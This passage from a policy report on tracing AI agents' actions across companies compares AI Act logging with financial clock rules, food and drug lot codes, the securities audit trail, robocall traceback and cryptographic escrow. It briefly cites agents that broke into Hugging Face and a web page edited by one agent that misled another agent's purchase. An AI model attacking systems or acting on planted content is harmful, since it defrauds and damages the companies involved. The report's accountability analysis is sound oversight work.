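| B (purchasing agent) | Yes | No | No | Not expressly, though B may need C's name to trace a fault | B | The national authority |
| C (catalogue tool server) | No | Only if its agreement with B says so | Only if its agreement with B says so | Only if its agreement with B says so | C | B, if their agreement allows it |
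| D (payment API) | No | No | No | No | D | Nobody expressly |
| E (agent that edited the page) | No | No | No | No | E | Nobody expressly |

Only B is certain to have a duty to log. A regulator who obtained B's log would probably find the order to C and the time of B's call according to B's clock. To trace the order through to the payment, the regulator would depend on C's agreement with B, and then on whatever C and D had chosen to record.

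The test is harsh because the law was never meant for reconstructing events across companies. Article 12 concerns the safety of a single product, and B's log could serve that purpose well, for example by showing that the agent often names unsuitable suppliers. But a safety problem that arises between two products that each work as designed would not show up clearly in either log.

### A clock rule written for joining

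One duty in EU financial law was written with the expectation that somebody would combine the records. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, trading venues and their members had to synchronize the clocks they used to timestamp reportable events, partly so that regulators could compare orders across venues and detect market abuse. A 2017 Commission regulation set how far those clocks could deviate from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time.

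| Who and what | Largest difference from UTC | Timestamps at least as fine as |
|---|---|---|
| Venue that takes more than 1 millisecond to process an order | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Faster venue | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Member using high-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Member trading by voice, or answering requests for quotes by hand | 1 second | 1 second |
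| Member trading in most other ways | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |

Firms also had to document how their clocks trace back to UTC and identify exactly where in their systems they apply timestamps. The location matters when matching records between firms, because one firm might stamp an order when it arrives and another after processing it. The EU has since moved the duty from MiFID II to a companion regulation, extended it to more kinds of firm, and replaced the 2017 rules.

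Two clocks that each stay within a tolerance of UTC can differ from each other by at most twice that tolerance. Tighter tolerances make it easier to match D's payment requests to C's orders. By the earlier formula, with one order every ten seconds and a handling time of half a second, there was a 35% chance that only one order fitted when the clocks might differ by 5 seconds. That chance would rise to about 64% if C and D each kept within 1 second of UTC, and to about 95% if each kept within 1 millisecond.

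At two orders per second, however, the chance is still about 36% even under the 1-millisecond rule, because C will probably be handling at least one other order when the request arrives. A busy service therefore needs a shared identifier, however accurate its clocks are. Securities rules require both identifiers and clocks for much the same reason.

The financial rule would be hard to copy in full because it binds licensed firms that regulators already know, whereas anyone can run a tool server. Equipment accurate to the microsecond would also be wasted on an agent that takes several seconds to choose a supplier. But ordinary internet time services keep a well-run server's clock within a small fraction of a second of UTC, so a 1-second rule for agents would cost very little.

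### Adding identifiers by standard or contract

The simplest way to improve the table would be to include the trace ID in every log entry about an outside call. B could start by using its contract to require C to record the trace ID that B sends, keep its clock within a second of UTC, store the entry for six months, and place the same terms on its own suppliers, which would extend the duty to D. Article 25 allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and suppliers, so the Office could publish a clause like this.

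A standard would work better for companies that have never negotiated with each other. If A, B, C and D all bought software that followed it, D would log the identifier even though it has never heard of B.

Data protection law is the most serious objection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The EU restated in the Omnibus that the GDPR applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. B can rely on that baseline because it has a legal duty to keep its log. C would be storing the identifier because of a contract, so it would need another legal basis, probably its legitimate interest in resolving disputes.

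A can link a trace ID to a customer, so the ID is personal data for A whenever the customer is a person. It is less clear whether the ID is personal data for D. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. Much depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the person, and a payment company often can. The GDPR may also change, since White & Case reports that amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

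Data minimization can also be a reason to use trace identifiers. An investigator without one has to compare names, amounts, addresses and times, and may have to search through many other customers' orders to find the right order. With a fresh trace ID for each order, D could look up a single entry and disclose nothing else. An identifier that followed a customer from one order to the next would be much harder to justify, because it would let every company in the chain build a profile of that customer.

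Storage cost seems a weaker objection. If B's agent made a million outside calls a day and each log entry grew by 200 bytes to hold the identifier, an accurate time and the other party's name, six months of entries would need about 37 gigabytes more storage. Changing old software and answering requests for records would cost more than the disks, and a small catalogue company with two engineers might reasonably refuse to do either for one customer.

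Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit what information is shared through the logs. If D's log named A and B, D would learn who C's customers are and could try to win their business. C could avoid this by restarting the trace and keeping the link to B in its own records. Prompts and reasoning are even more sensitive, but matching the logs does not require them.

The case for a per-order identifier and a modest clock rule seems strong, unlike the case for sharing contents by default. The objections are mostly about what companies attach to the identifier and who can search for it.

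### Questions the Act leaves open

The Act defines duties for "an AI system", but companies that connect their agents can disagree about where one system ends. Company A's assistant and company B's agent could be two systems with two providers, or components of a single system for buying spare parts. If they are a single system, someone would have to be its provider and log all of it, but no company has put the combined system on the market under its own name.

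It is also unclear whether A is a deployer when it sends B a task. Under the Act's definition, printed alongside *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the answer depends on whether A uses B's agent "under its authority". A chose B and gave the instruction, but B controls the agent's settings, tools and servers. If A is a deployer, it has to monitor an agent whose internal steps it cannot see.

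*Ahead of the Curve* (Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2025), a report for the think tank The Future Society on how the Act governs AI agents, divides the work along the value chain. Model providers build the basic safety infrastructure, system providers adapt it to a particular use, and deployers apply it in operation. This division suits the companies behind a single agent, since each builds on what the previous one supplied. It is harder to apply to agents A and B because neither is a component of the other.

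The Omnibus did not address these questions. It does mention agentic AI in a list of codes that define which technologies the bodies responsible for assessing high-risk systems may assess. Agentic AI shares a code with "other emerging AI technologies".

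## Food and drug traceability rules as models

The AI Act sets duties for one system at a time. Food and drug regulators have a longer history of tracing goods through chains of companies, many of which have never dealt with each other. Some of their rules require each company to identify only its direct suppliers and customers, while others require a serial number on every package.

### One step back, one step forward

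According to *Traceability in the Food Chain* (2013), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, the EU adopted traceability as a principle of food law after the food crises of the 1990s, most notably BSE ("mad cow disease"). Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) requires every food business to be able to identify whoever supplied it with a food or ingredient and every business it supplied, and to give this information to the authorities on demand. The European Commission's *Safety requirements* notes that shops are exempt from identifying the consumers who buy from them.

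An investigator traces such a chain by asking one company after another. No company has to install a common system or show its supplier list to a competitor. In the wrong-payment case, D would name C, C would name B, and B would name A. Their default logs would probably be enough for that.

But the method identifies companies rather than batches. If C sent D 500 payment requests that day, knowing that C was the sender doesn't show which order led to the disputed payment. The uncertainty also grows along the chain. If each company can only narrow its source to k possible suppliers, an investigator who goes back n steps may have to consider

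kⁿ

companies. With five possible suppliers at each of three steps, that is 125.

### Five complete traces out of forty

The US introduced one-step records for food in the mid-2000s. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009) describes a test of how well they worked. The office, a watchdog for the US health department, bought ten types of food and drink in each of four cities, then asked the companies in each product's supply chain where the product had come from.

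| Result | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Traced through every stage | 5 | Three cartons of eggs, a yogurt, a bottle of water |
| Only the likely handlers identified | 31 | A bag of flour |
| Likely handlers not identified | 4 | A tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice, a bottle of water |

Even the five successes were mostly easy cases, since the eggs had gone straight from a farm to a shop. But the test was strict, because the office counted a product as traced only if ten or fewer farms had contributed to its lot (production batch). The office also warned that its results do not apply to the whole food supply.

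The main problem was that companies could not connect a product to a particular delivery. None of the 21 retailers that the office interviewed kept lot information, nor did 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage companies, and the law did not require them to. Mixing products from different sources made tracing even harder. One storage company did not know whose wheat was in the bag of flour, so it listed every farm that had supplied the company in the previous harvest season.

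Some companies also failed to follow the existing rules. Of the 118 facilities that had to keep records, 59% could not supply all the required contact details for their sources, recipients and transporters. A quarter of the managers who answered the question had never heard of the requirement.

Still, the records provided at least a list of likely handlers for 36 of the 40 products. Such a list could be enough to warn companies about a danger but would often be too vague to identify the farm responsible.

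### Lot codes in the US food traceability rule

Congress called for better records of high-risk foods in the Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the resulting rule under section 204 in 2022. It covers a list of foods that includes leafy greens, tomatoes, shell eggs and certain cheeses.

The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires companies to make a record at each of seven "critical tracking events": harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt of fish on land, shipping, receiving and transformation. Transformation means processing a food or changing its packaging, and includes mixing several lots.

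The FDA's *Food Traceability Rule* requires companies to record facts called "key data elements" at each event. A company that ships tomatoes must record the lot code, product, quantity, date, sender's location and recipient's location. It must also send these to the recipient, so both companies hold matching records.

The lot code links records across companies. A company assigns one when it first packs a crop, receives fish from a boat, or transforms a food. Everyone else must leave the code unchanged until the next transformation. The records must also identify where the company assigned the code, which the rule calls the lot code source. The FDA's *Traceability Lot Code* explains that this lets investigators skip steps. They can go straight from a shop's record to the packer without visiting each distributor in between.

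A company may replace its source's name with a web address that only the FDA can open, which protects its supplier list. C could do the same by sending D a link that identifies B only to an authorized investigator. D could then record where an order came from without learning that B is C's customer.

When the FDA asks for records, a company must provide them within 24 hours or another reasonable time that the FDA accepts. During an outbreak, it may have to supply a sortable spreadsheet. The rule lets each company choose its own lot size, but using smaller lots can make recalls smaller.

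### A salad traced from shop to farm

The FDA's *Proposed Rule*, which illustrates the 2020 draft, uses a salad kit made with cherry tomatoes and iceberg lettuce as its example. The trace below uses the same tomato lot but applies the final rule. The other codes and quantities are invented.

A shopper falls ill, and the shop's records show that the kit came from lot `KIT-0922-A`.

| Company | Event | Lot code | Main contents of the record |
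|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Receiving | `KIT-0922-A` | 40 kits from a distributor, with the processor's plant as the lot code source |
| Processor | Transformation | `KIT-0922-A` (new) | 1,000 kits, made from 25 cases of `TOM-CHE-TTF1-091620` and 40 cases of `LET-ICE-0917` |
| Tomato packer | Initial packing | `TOM-CHE-TTF1-091620` | The farm, field, harvester and harvest date |

The investigator can go from the shop to the processor without waiting for the distributor. The kit's code did not exist until the processor made the kits, so no farm record contains it. The trace can continue only because the processor must record the code of each tomato and lettuce lot and the quantity it used. The investigator then traces the tomatoes and lettuce separately. The croutons and dressing may not be on the FDA's list, in which case tracing them could depend on one-step records.

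The quantities also help the investigator trace forward. If the packer shipped 200 cases of the tomato lot and the processor used 25 in these kits, the other 175 must have gone somewhere else, and a recall should account for them too.

The FDA describes the date format in its sample code as day, month, year, but `091620` stands for 16 September 2020. This mismatch would not affect an investigator who matched the whole code, but one who tried to read the date from it might search for the wrong harvest.

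Some processing steps break the chain of traceability records. In the FDA's *Supply Chain Examples* (2023), a processor cans fresh tuna, and the canned product is no longer on the Food Traceability List. A company that makes tuna salad from it must record the new salad lot but not the receipt of the tuna. The FDA's *Supply Chain Examples* (2025) describes another exemption, for eggs from different farms that a processor mixes under written agreements. Facilities that must register with the FDA then need to record only the immediate supplier and the next recipient of those eggs.

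### The same trace for an agent's order

B's agent also made something new out of several ingredients. Suppose B treated the writing of its order to C as a transformation. Its record could look like this:

```
new lot:  b.example/out/5d13…e8a0       order to C: HX-204, supplier-31
made:     2026-10-07T09:58:40Z
inputs:   a.example/out/41be…07da       A's message
          parts-wiki.example/9f2c…41d7  public page, version 7
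          c.example/out/77c0…12bd       catalogue entry for HX-204
          b.example/mem/30fa…6c55       note saved on 5 October
```

If C kept a similar record, an investigator could start from the payment and work backwards:

1. D's record contains the code of the payment instruction it received from C.
2. C's transformation record lists B's order as an input to that instruction.
3. B's record lists version 7 of the public page as an input to the order.
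4. The website's history shows that E's agent wrote version 7.

A trace ID could connect D to B. The lot codes add the connection to E, because they follow the content rather than the request. If the page turned out to be false, B could also use them to stop pending payments on every other order that lists version 7. PROV's derivation relation could express the same links, but PROV does not require them, whereas the food rule makes the list of inputs compulsory.

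Tomatoes keep the same lot code while companies store and ship them, so investigators can skip those companies when tracing the tomatoes to their source. AI agents rewrite most of what they receive, and each rewrite would change the code, so investigators could skip few agents.

### Delays to the food rule

Nobody has had to follow the food traceability rule yet. According to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Delays FSMA 204 Traceability Rule Compliance Date by 30 Months*, Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA) in 2010 and told the FDA to propose traceability requirements by January 2013. After the FDA missed that deadline, the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued, and a court ordered the agency to propose them by September 2020.

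The original compliance date was 20 January 2026. The FDA proposed moving it to 20 July 2028, and Congress then told the agency not to enforce the rule before that date. The earliest enforcement will therefore come more than 17 years after the law passed.

The rule could still be weakened. Shops and restaurants with food sales of up to $250,000 a year are already exempt. National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Enforcement Discretion for Small Retailers and Restaurants* (2026) reports that in October the FDA proposed not enforcing the rule against those with sales of up to $1 million. The agency also scheduled a meeting for 6 November on possible changes to lot-level tracing, the central part of the rule. In an opinion piece that month in *Publisher's Platform*, Marler (2026) argued that the rule's survival would be decided on 11 December.

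### Evidence from outbreaks and a pilot

Outbreaks have so far tested only the older record-keeping rules. Past investigations of romaine lettuce often took weeks to narrow down the possible sources, according to National Law Review's *From Farm to Fork* (2026). Meanwhile, companies with no connection to the illness had to stop shipments or recall products. Many had records, but investigators struggled to link them. After an *E. coli* outbreak in 2018 that made 210 people ill, the FDA's traceback led to 36 fields on 23 farms.

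Investigators can compensate for vague records by comparing several patients. Suppose there are N possible farms, and the records for each patient leave a fraction f of them under suspicion. If the lists are independent, the number of innocent farms that appear on the lists of all m patients is about

N × fᵐ

If there are 200 farms and each patient's list contains 20% of them, about 1.6 innocent farms appear on all the lists after three patients and almost none after five. Real cases are harder because large farms appear on many lists. If many customers paid the same wrong supplier, investigators could use the same method to compare the pages that their purchasing agents had read, but a single wrong payment would leave them nothing to compare.

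Public evidence about recent tracebacks is limited. *FDA declares end to outbreak linked to Trader Joe's chicken wraps* (Beach, 2026) reports that the FDA released a heavily redacted summary of one investigation into an outbreak of Cyclospora, an intestinal parasite, in the summer of 2026. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to judge how well the records worked.

Walmart and IBM reported in 2017 that a pilot of a shared digital record had cut the time to trace a package of sliced mangoes to its farm from nearly seven days to 2.2 seconds. The companies had entered the data beforehand, so the pilot shows how quickly a computer can search good records, but not how often suppliers will keep them.

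### Serial numbers on medicines

The US has gone further with prescription drugs. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each package carries its own identifier. According to Freyr Solutions, a consultancy, the identifier is a two-dimensional barcode containing a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. When a manufacturer, wholesaler or pharmacy sells a package on, it must send the buyer electronic transaction information and a statement that the sale meets the law's conditions.

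A drug package usually keeps its serial number until it reaches the pharmacy, so it is easier to trace than a mixed food such as a salad. The number works much like a trace ID that every company must preserve. A buyer can also ask the manufacturer to check whether the number is genuine. Paperwork alone offers weaker protection. In 2022, the drug maker Gilead said in a US lawsuit that distributors had sold tens of thousands of counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines with forged documents about their origin.

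Companies need a common format to exchange these records. The FDA recommends EPCIS, a standard from GS1, the organization behind retail barcodes. An EPCIS event specifies the objects involved, the time and place, and the business step, such as shipping. One type of event records that a company packed particular bottles into a case. Another records a transformation, with its inputs and outputs. Drug companies rarely need the second type, but B's record of its order would fit it well.

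The electronic exchange requirements took effect on 27 November 2023, according to *A Refill on Relief*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The FDA allowed companies an extra year, then exempted those that had connected their systems to their trading partners' or had documented their attempts to do so. Those exemptions ended in stages during 2025, so the requirements now apply to manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies unless the FDA has granted them an individual waiver.

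The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* still exempts small pharmacies, those with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians, until 27 November 2027. Their suppliers are also allowed to use older methods when dealing with them, so a package's electronic trail may stop just before it reaches the patient. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) attributes these pharmacies' difficulty in complying to limited resources and infrastructure. The FDA is now studying whether they can find and afford suitable software.

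The drug system probably advanced faster than the food system because it is easier to run. Manufacturers number each package once, companies need licences, and three wholesalers handle most of the US market. Food has many more small producers and is transformed repeatedly, and chains of AI agents look more like food in both respects.

### From lots to AI actions

AI developers have borrowed the bill of materials from manufacturing to list a model's datasets and software components. This list describes a system before it acts. No established proposal seems to apply the concepts of food lots and tracking events to agents' actions, so the mapping in the table is this report's own analysis.

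| Food or drug rule | Counterpart for agents | In the wrong-payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Lot code | An identifier for one version of a text or one output | The hash of version 7 |
| Package serial number | A trace ID for one request | `7c1e…5c28` |
| Critical tracking event | A read, a message, a tool call or a payment | B's agent fetches the page |
| Transformation | An agent creates an output from its inputs | B's agent writes the order |
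| Lot code source | The company that created the output | B, perhaps behind a restricted link |
| Verification request | A company checks that another really issued an identifier | C asks B whether it sent the order |
| Recall | A company cancels outputs based on a bad input and removes it from its agents' memory | B stops payments on orders that list version 7 |

### Copies that nobody uses up

If a food packer ships 200 cases and the records account for only 180, an investigator knows that 20 are missing. The same check doesn't work for a web page, because any number of agents can read it without using it up. B can find every use it recorded, but nobody can show that they have found every other reader.

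Copying also makes a recall less complete than removing a bad salad from a shop's shelves, because a false sentence may survive in caches, summaries and other agents' memories. But information can be easier to test than food. B can keep an exact copy of the page and run its agent again with and without it, whereas people may eat contaminated lettuce before investigators can test it.

### A context with thousands of ingredients

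An agent's context, the text its model works from, can contain thousands of passages from many sources, so it is more like flour from a hundred farms than a salad kit with a few ingredients. If the agent's answers are then used as sources, the lists of sources grow, as provenance labels do when an agent merges its notes.

Long lists also make recalls too broad. Suppose each order lists 40 pages, only one of which determined the supplier, and each page was equally likely to be that one. If B cancelled all 400 orders that listed a particular false page, it would cancel about 390 that the page had not affected. Food quantities give some idea of how much each lot contributed. For agents, word counts would be a poor substitute, because a single sentence can matter more than a thousand other pages.

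The USDA Economic Research Service's *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* describes food traceability systems that differ in how far back they go, how precisely they identify a source, and how many attributes they track. Companies could make similar choices for AI agents. Like the FDA's food list, a list of high-risk actions could limit detailed records to payments, deleted files and changes to access rights. Listing a language model's training data would be infeasible, but the model's version could count as one input. The inspector general's office similarly treated a water supply as the "farm" for some of the products it studied.

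### Fast actions and unregistered operators

A 24-hour deadline for providing records suits food shipments but can be too slow for AI agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted every 22 seconds on average, so records that arrived a day later would have helped investigators but done little to stop the attack. A regulator could set a shorter deadline for agents' records, because computers can search records much faster than a food company's staff can search paper files.

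Fast tracing helps only if someone can act on the result. The USDA Economic Research Service warns that lot tracking does not improve safety unless a company links it to an effective safety control system. B would need software that could hold pending payments as soon as somebody reported a bad page. If the software only listed the affected orders, D might pay them all before anyone at B read the list.

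Food and drug rules also assume that regulators can find most of the companies involved, but anyone can run an agent or a tool server. Under the food rules, a company that receives a listed food without a lot code from an exempt supplier must usually assign one itself. B could likewise assign a code to E's page when B's agent read it, even if E kept no records and B did not know who E was.

Drug law instead requires companies to trade only with authorized partners. In April 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff, the FDA sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, partly because the company could not show that its trading partners were authorized. A similar rule for agents would make the chain easier to investigate, but B's agent could then read or buy only from approved companies. That may be reasonable for the companies that handle the money, but it would exclude most of the web if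 it applied to every page an agent reads.

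## Pooling records or holding them in escrow

Somebody has to combine the companies' records of the wrong payment. Companies A to D could send everything to a central database as it happens, or keep their own records and answer when asked where the payment request came from, or deposit sealed copies that outsiders can open only on agreed conditions. US securities firms already report to a central database, and US telephone carriers answer similar queries. The cryptography for sealed records is well established, but nobody seems to have applied it to the logs of agents run by different companies.

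### A central database of US securities orders

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records orders for US shares and listed options. The SEC, the US securities regulator, required it after the market plunge of May 2010, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that regulators previously had to merge records from several systems and could not match some records accurately because they had no suitable field in common. The exchanges reported the CAT complete in July 2024.

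Brokers and exchanges report when they receive or originate an order, send it to another firm, change it, cancel it or execute it. Both the sender and the receiver report a handoff, so if one firm fails to report, the other's record still shows that a report is missing.

No identifier has to survive the whole chain. Each firm uses its own order number, and the two firms at a handoff also report a number that they share. The CAT's operator then joins the pieces in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". For the machine part, the reports could look like this:

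```
A sends     A-301   as m-77
B receives  m-77    as B-5520
B sends     B-5520  as m-78
C receives  m-78    as C-204
C sends     C-204   as m-79
D receives  m-79    as D-9913
```

The operator would match `m-77` to `m-77`, then `B-5520` to `B-5520`, and so on, and give all six entries one overall number. E's edit would appear only if the rules also required websites to report writes and reads.

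Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade. By noon, the operator tells them which records contain errors. Firms have until 8 a.m. on the third day to correct those records, and regulators receive the linked records by 8 a.m. on the sixth. Ordinary tracing has no step for telling firms about errors in their records, so C might never find out that its software drops B's trace ID.

The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026), published by the exchanges that run the system, gives daily error rates for links between records. The table shows the equities figures for 19 trading days in February and March 2026. The medians are calculated from the daily rates.

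| Type of link | Median error at first | Median after corrections | Worst day, before and after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps within one firm | 0.0059% | 0.0056% | 0.0250%, then 0.0245% |
| Orders sent to another firm | 0.0194% | 0.0131% | 0.1962%, then 0.1941% |
| Orders received from another firm | 0.0840% | 0.0617% | 1.5276%, then 0.0288% |
| Orders sent to an exchange | 0.0006% | 0.0005% | 0.3072%, then 0.0005% |

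Even after corrections, the median error rate for orders received from another firm was about 11 times the median for steps within a firm. But all the rates are low. If A to D had the same rates, about one order in 500 would have a broken chain after three handoffs and two internal steps.

Many of the errors are late records rather than incorrect ones. On 3 March, the system processed 107 billion equities records and found 111 million errors, of which 99 million were late records. The overall error rate also varies from month to month. The April issue of CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) put it at 0.4606% for equities in March, and the August issue put it at 0.0904% in July.

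### What the database costs, and who pays

The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of $55.8 million, but the initial budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. At the 2024 volume, that is roughly a dollar per million records, excluding what brokers spend preparing their reports.

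Storage is a large part of the cost. In March 2026, the SEC let the exchanges delete all data older than three years, and some other data sooner. Regulators investigating a four-year-old fraud will therefore have to find the evidence elsewhere. Mondaq's *The CAT’s New Diet* estimates that these deletions save $23.5 million to $32 million a year.

The firms have gone to court over how the system is funded. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that an appeals court struck down the funding model in July 2025 but left the system intact. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the charge for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that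 model too, in March 2026. In May, SIFMA, a brokers' trade body, filed a *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), asking the court for permission to support them.

On 20 November, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from its 29 owners and paying for it with money from Congress. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC would recover that money through fees on the exchanges, which would probably pass them on, so brokers and their customers might still pay. Reporting would stay much the same, but the exchanges would have to meet some of the clock rules for the first time. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

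Others want to abolish the database. CNA notes that the conservative manifesto Project 2025 called for this. The exchanges told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*).

### Taking names out of the pool

The American Securities Association argues that collecting investors' personal information violated their constitutional right to privacy. A separate class action disputes the SEC's authority to require the database at all. A Texas court had put that case on hold until July 2026.

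The SEC has removed most personal data from the CAT. It dropped Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and names, addresses and years of birth for US individuals in 2025. In January 2026, it made these changes permanent and extended them to foreign customers and companies. From 7 December, the CAT's software was due to reject files that still contained names or addresses.

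Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. Each broker converts the customer's Social Security number into another value, and an isolated part of the CAT converts that value into a customer ID. A regulator has to ask the broker for the customer's name. The method is weaker for foreign customers, who may have several government ID numbers and therefore several customer IDs.

A database for agents could work the same way. A to D would report identifiers, times and the parties to each handoff, but not prompts or names. Even those records would show who buys from whom, and the database would lack some of the CAT's advantages. The CAT's reporters need a licence to trade, and the orders they report have a standard set of details, whereas an agent's message can contain anything.

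### Following an illegal call from carrier to carrier

A carrier that delivers a scam call may know only which carrier handed it over. In the US, the Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, follows such calls to their source. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made it the official traceback body in 2020 under a 2019 law against illegal robocalls. The process works like this:

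1. The group obtains the number called, the number displayed and the time, for instance from a victim or a monitored phone line.
2. It asks the carrier that delivered the call which carrier sent it.
3. It asks that carrier the same question and continues up the chain.
4. The carrier where the call began identifies its customer.

Since January 2024, every US carrier in a call's path has had to answer a request within 24 hours, not counting weekends and federal holidays. A request that arrives outside business hours counts as arriving at 8 a.m. on the next business day. If a carrier breaks the FCC's rules, the FCC can remove it from a national database, and other carriers must then refuse its calls.

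The group starts thousands of tracebacks a year, but fewer find the caller. A trace can end at a carrier that does not answer, or at a foreign carrier outside the FCC's reach. If each carrier answers 95% of the time, a trace through six carriers succeeds in about 74% of cases (0.95⁶). The law requires the FCC to publish which carriers refuse to take part.

To trace the wrong payment, a coordinator would question D, C and B in turn, which could take three working days at 24 hours per answer. Food inspectors work similarly, but the telephone system has a standing coordinator and a fixed deadline. Each company would tell the coordinator only about its neighbour, and nobody would pay to store billions of records about orders that went well.

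Telephone calls are easier to trace than agents' tasks for two reasons. First, a call normally has the same destination number and nearly the same time at every carrier, so each carrier can find it in its records. B's order to C is a new message, and B can name A only if B recorded which incoming task led to the order. Second, carriers keep call records to bill each other. B and C have similar reasons to keep records of paid orders, but not of visits to free public web pages.

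### Where caller authentication disappears

Carriers also have a system, STIR/SHAKEN, that resembles a signed trace header. The originating carrier signs a small token containing the calling number, the number called, the time, a unique identifier and a grade. The top grade, A, means the carrier knows the customer and the customer is allowed to use the number. The lowest, C, means only that the carrier knows where the call entered its network. The receiving carrier checks the signature before it decides how to label the call.

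The token travels in a header that only internet-based calls have. Older circuit-switched links carry the voice and the number but have no place for the header, so a single such link in the path removes the token. The next modern carrier can sign a new token, usually with the lowest grade, but the new token shows only where the call entered that carrier's network. TransNexus, a telecoms software company, found that only about two in five calls arrived with a signature in 2024. In April 2025, the FCC proposed requiring carriers with older links to authenticate calls by other means.

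Traceback still works on these calls because it relies on each carrier's own records. For agents, this suggests using trace IDs where they survive and asking the operators otherwise. C would need to answer questions only about the orders whose IDs were lost.

### Sealing a log under split keys

In a sealed arrangement, B deposits its records before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute, but nobody can read them yet. B encrypts the record of each order with a new random key. It then splits the key among several holders and deletes its own copy, although it may keep its ordinary logs.

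Cutting the key's text into pieces would be unsafe because each piece would reveal part of the key. Adi Shamir's 1979 method avoids this. Suppose the key K is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. B picks a random number, say 3, and gives holder number x the remainder of 7 + 3x after division by 11.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
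| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

If holders 1 and 3 agree to open the record, they compute 3 × 10 − 5 = 25. The random number cancels out, so 25 and 2K both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. The only possible key is 7, since 2 × 7 = 14 also leaves 3. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys fits a share of 10 equally well. Real keys have 256 bits, and the same method works for any number of holders.

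B chooses how many holders must agree. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 5% chance of a breach and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, and that these events are independent. If any three holders can open the record, the chance of a leak is about 0.1%, and the chance that the record stays shut when it should open is about 0.9%. With a single holder, those risks would be 5% and 10%.

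The conditions for opening the records need as much care as the mathematics. A, B and C might agree that the holders release their key shares when a customer disputes a payment and an arbitrator confirms the order number. If each order has its own key, the investigator can then read only that order's records.

B could also deposit an encrypted file of nonsense, and nobody would know until someone opened it. The holders could guard against this by opening a few test orders at random. A Merkle proof could show that the sealed entry has not changed since B logged it, but not that it was true. The Clipper chip, a US government scheme from 1993, had a related weakness. It encrypted phone calls, and each chip's key was split between two federal agencies so that investigators could listen with legal permission. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption working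 while defeating the part that gave the government access.

### Finding shared values and nothing else

Two companies may not want to share any records with each other until they know they are investigating the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed that they were by comparing credentials directly. Private set intersection lets two companies find the values that appear in both their logs without showing each other the rest.

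If B and D exchanged hashes of the values instead, D could hash guesses until it had read B's entire list. An order number such as `PO-88141` has only 100,000 possibilities, and an IPv4 address has only about 4.3 billion. Adding a random value, as signed receipts do, would not help, because B and D would have to use the same one to get matching hashes, and either could then use it to test guesses. Hashing is reasonably safe only for long random values, which include many credentials but few order numbers, names or email addresses.

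Private set intersection instead gives each company a secret that the other never sees. Suppose B has found four leaked credentials in its logs and D has found three.

1. Both companies use the same public function to turn each credential into a number.
2. B raises its numbers to a secret power, here 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. D does the same with its own secret power, 7.
3. They exchange the results in shuffled order.
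4. Each applies its own secret to the numbers it received and returns them in the order they arrived.
5. Each compares the two lists of numbers that have been through both secrets.

| Credential | Held by | Starting number | After B's secret | After D's secret | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | B | 4 | 18 | | 6 |
| k2 | B and D | 9 | 16 | 4 | **18** |
| k3 | B | 13 | 12 | | 16 |
| k4 | B and D | 6 | 9 | 3 | **4** |
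| k5 | D | 12 | | 16 | 2 |

The order of the two secrets doesn't matter, because (9³)⁷ and (9⁷)³ are the same number. B's final list is 6, 18, 16 and 4, and D's is 18, 4 and 2. The two matches are k2 and k4. B learns that D has one other credential and D learns that B has two others, but neither learns what they are. With numbers this small, either could work out the other's secret by hand, but real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do so.

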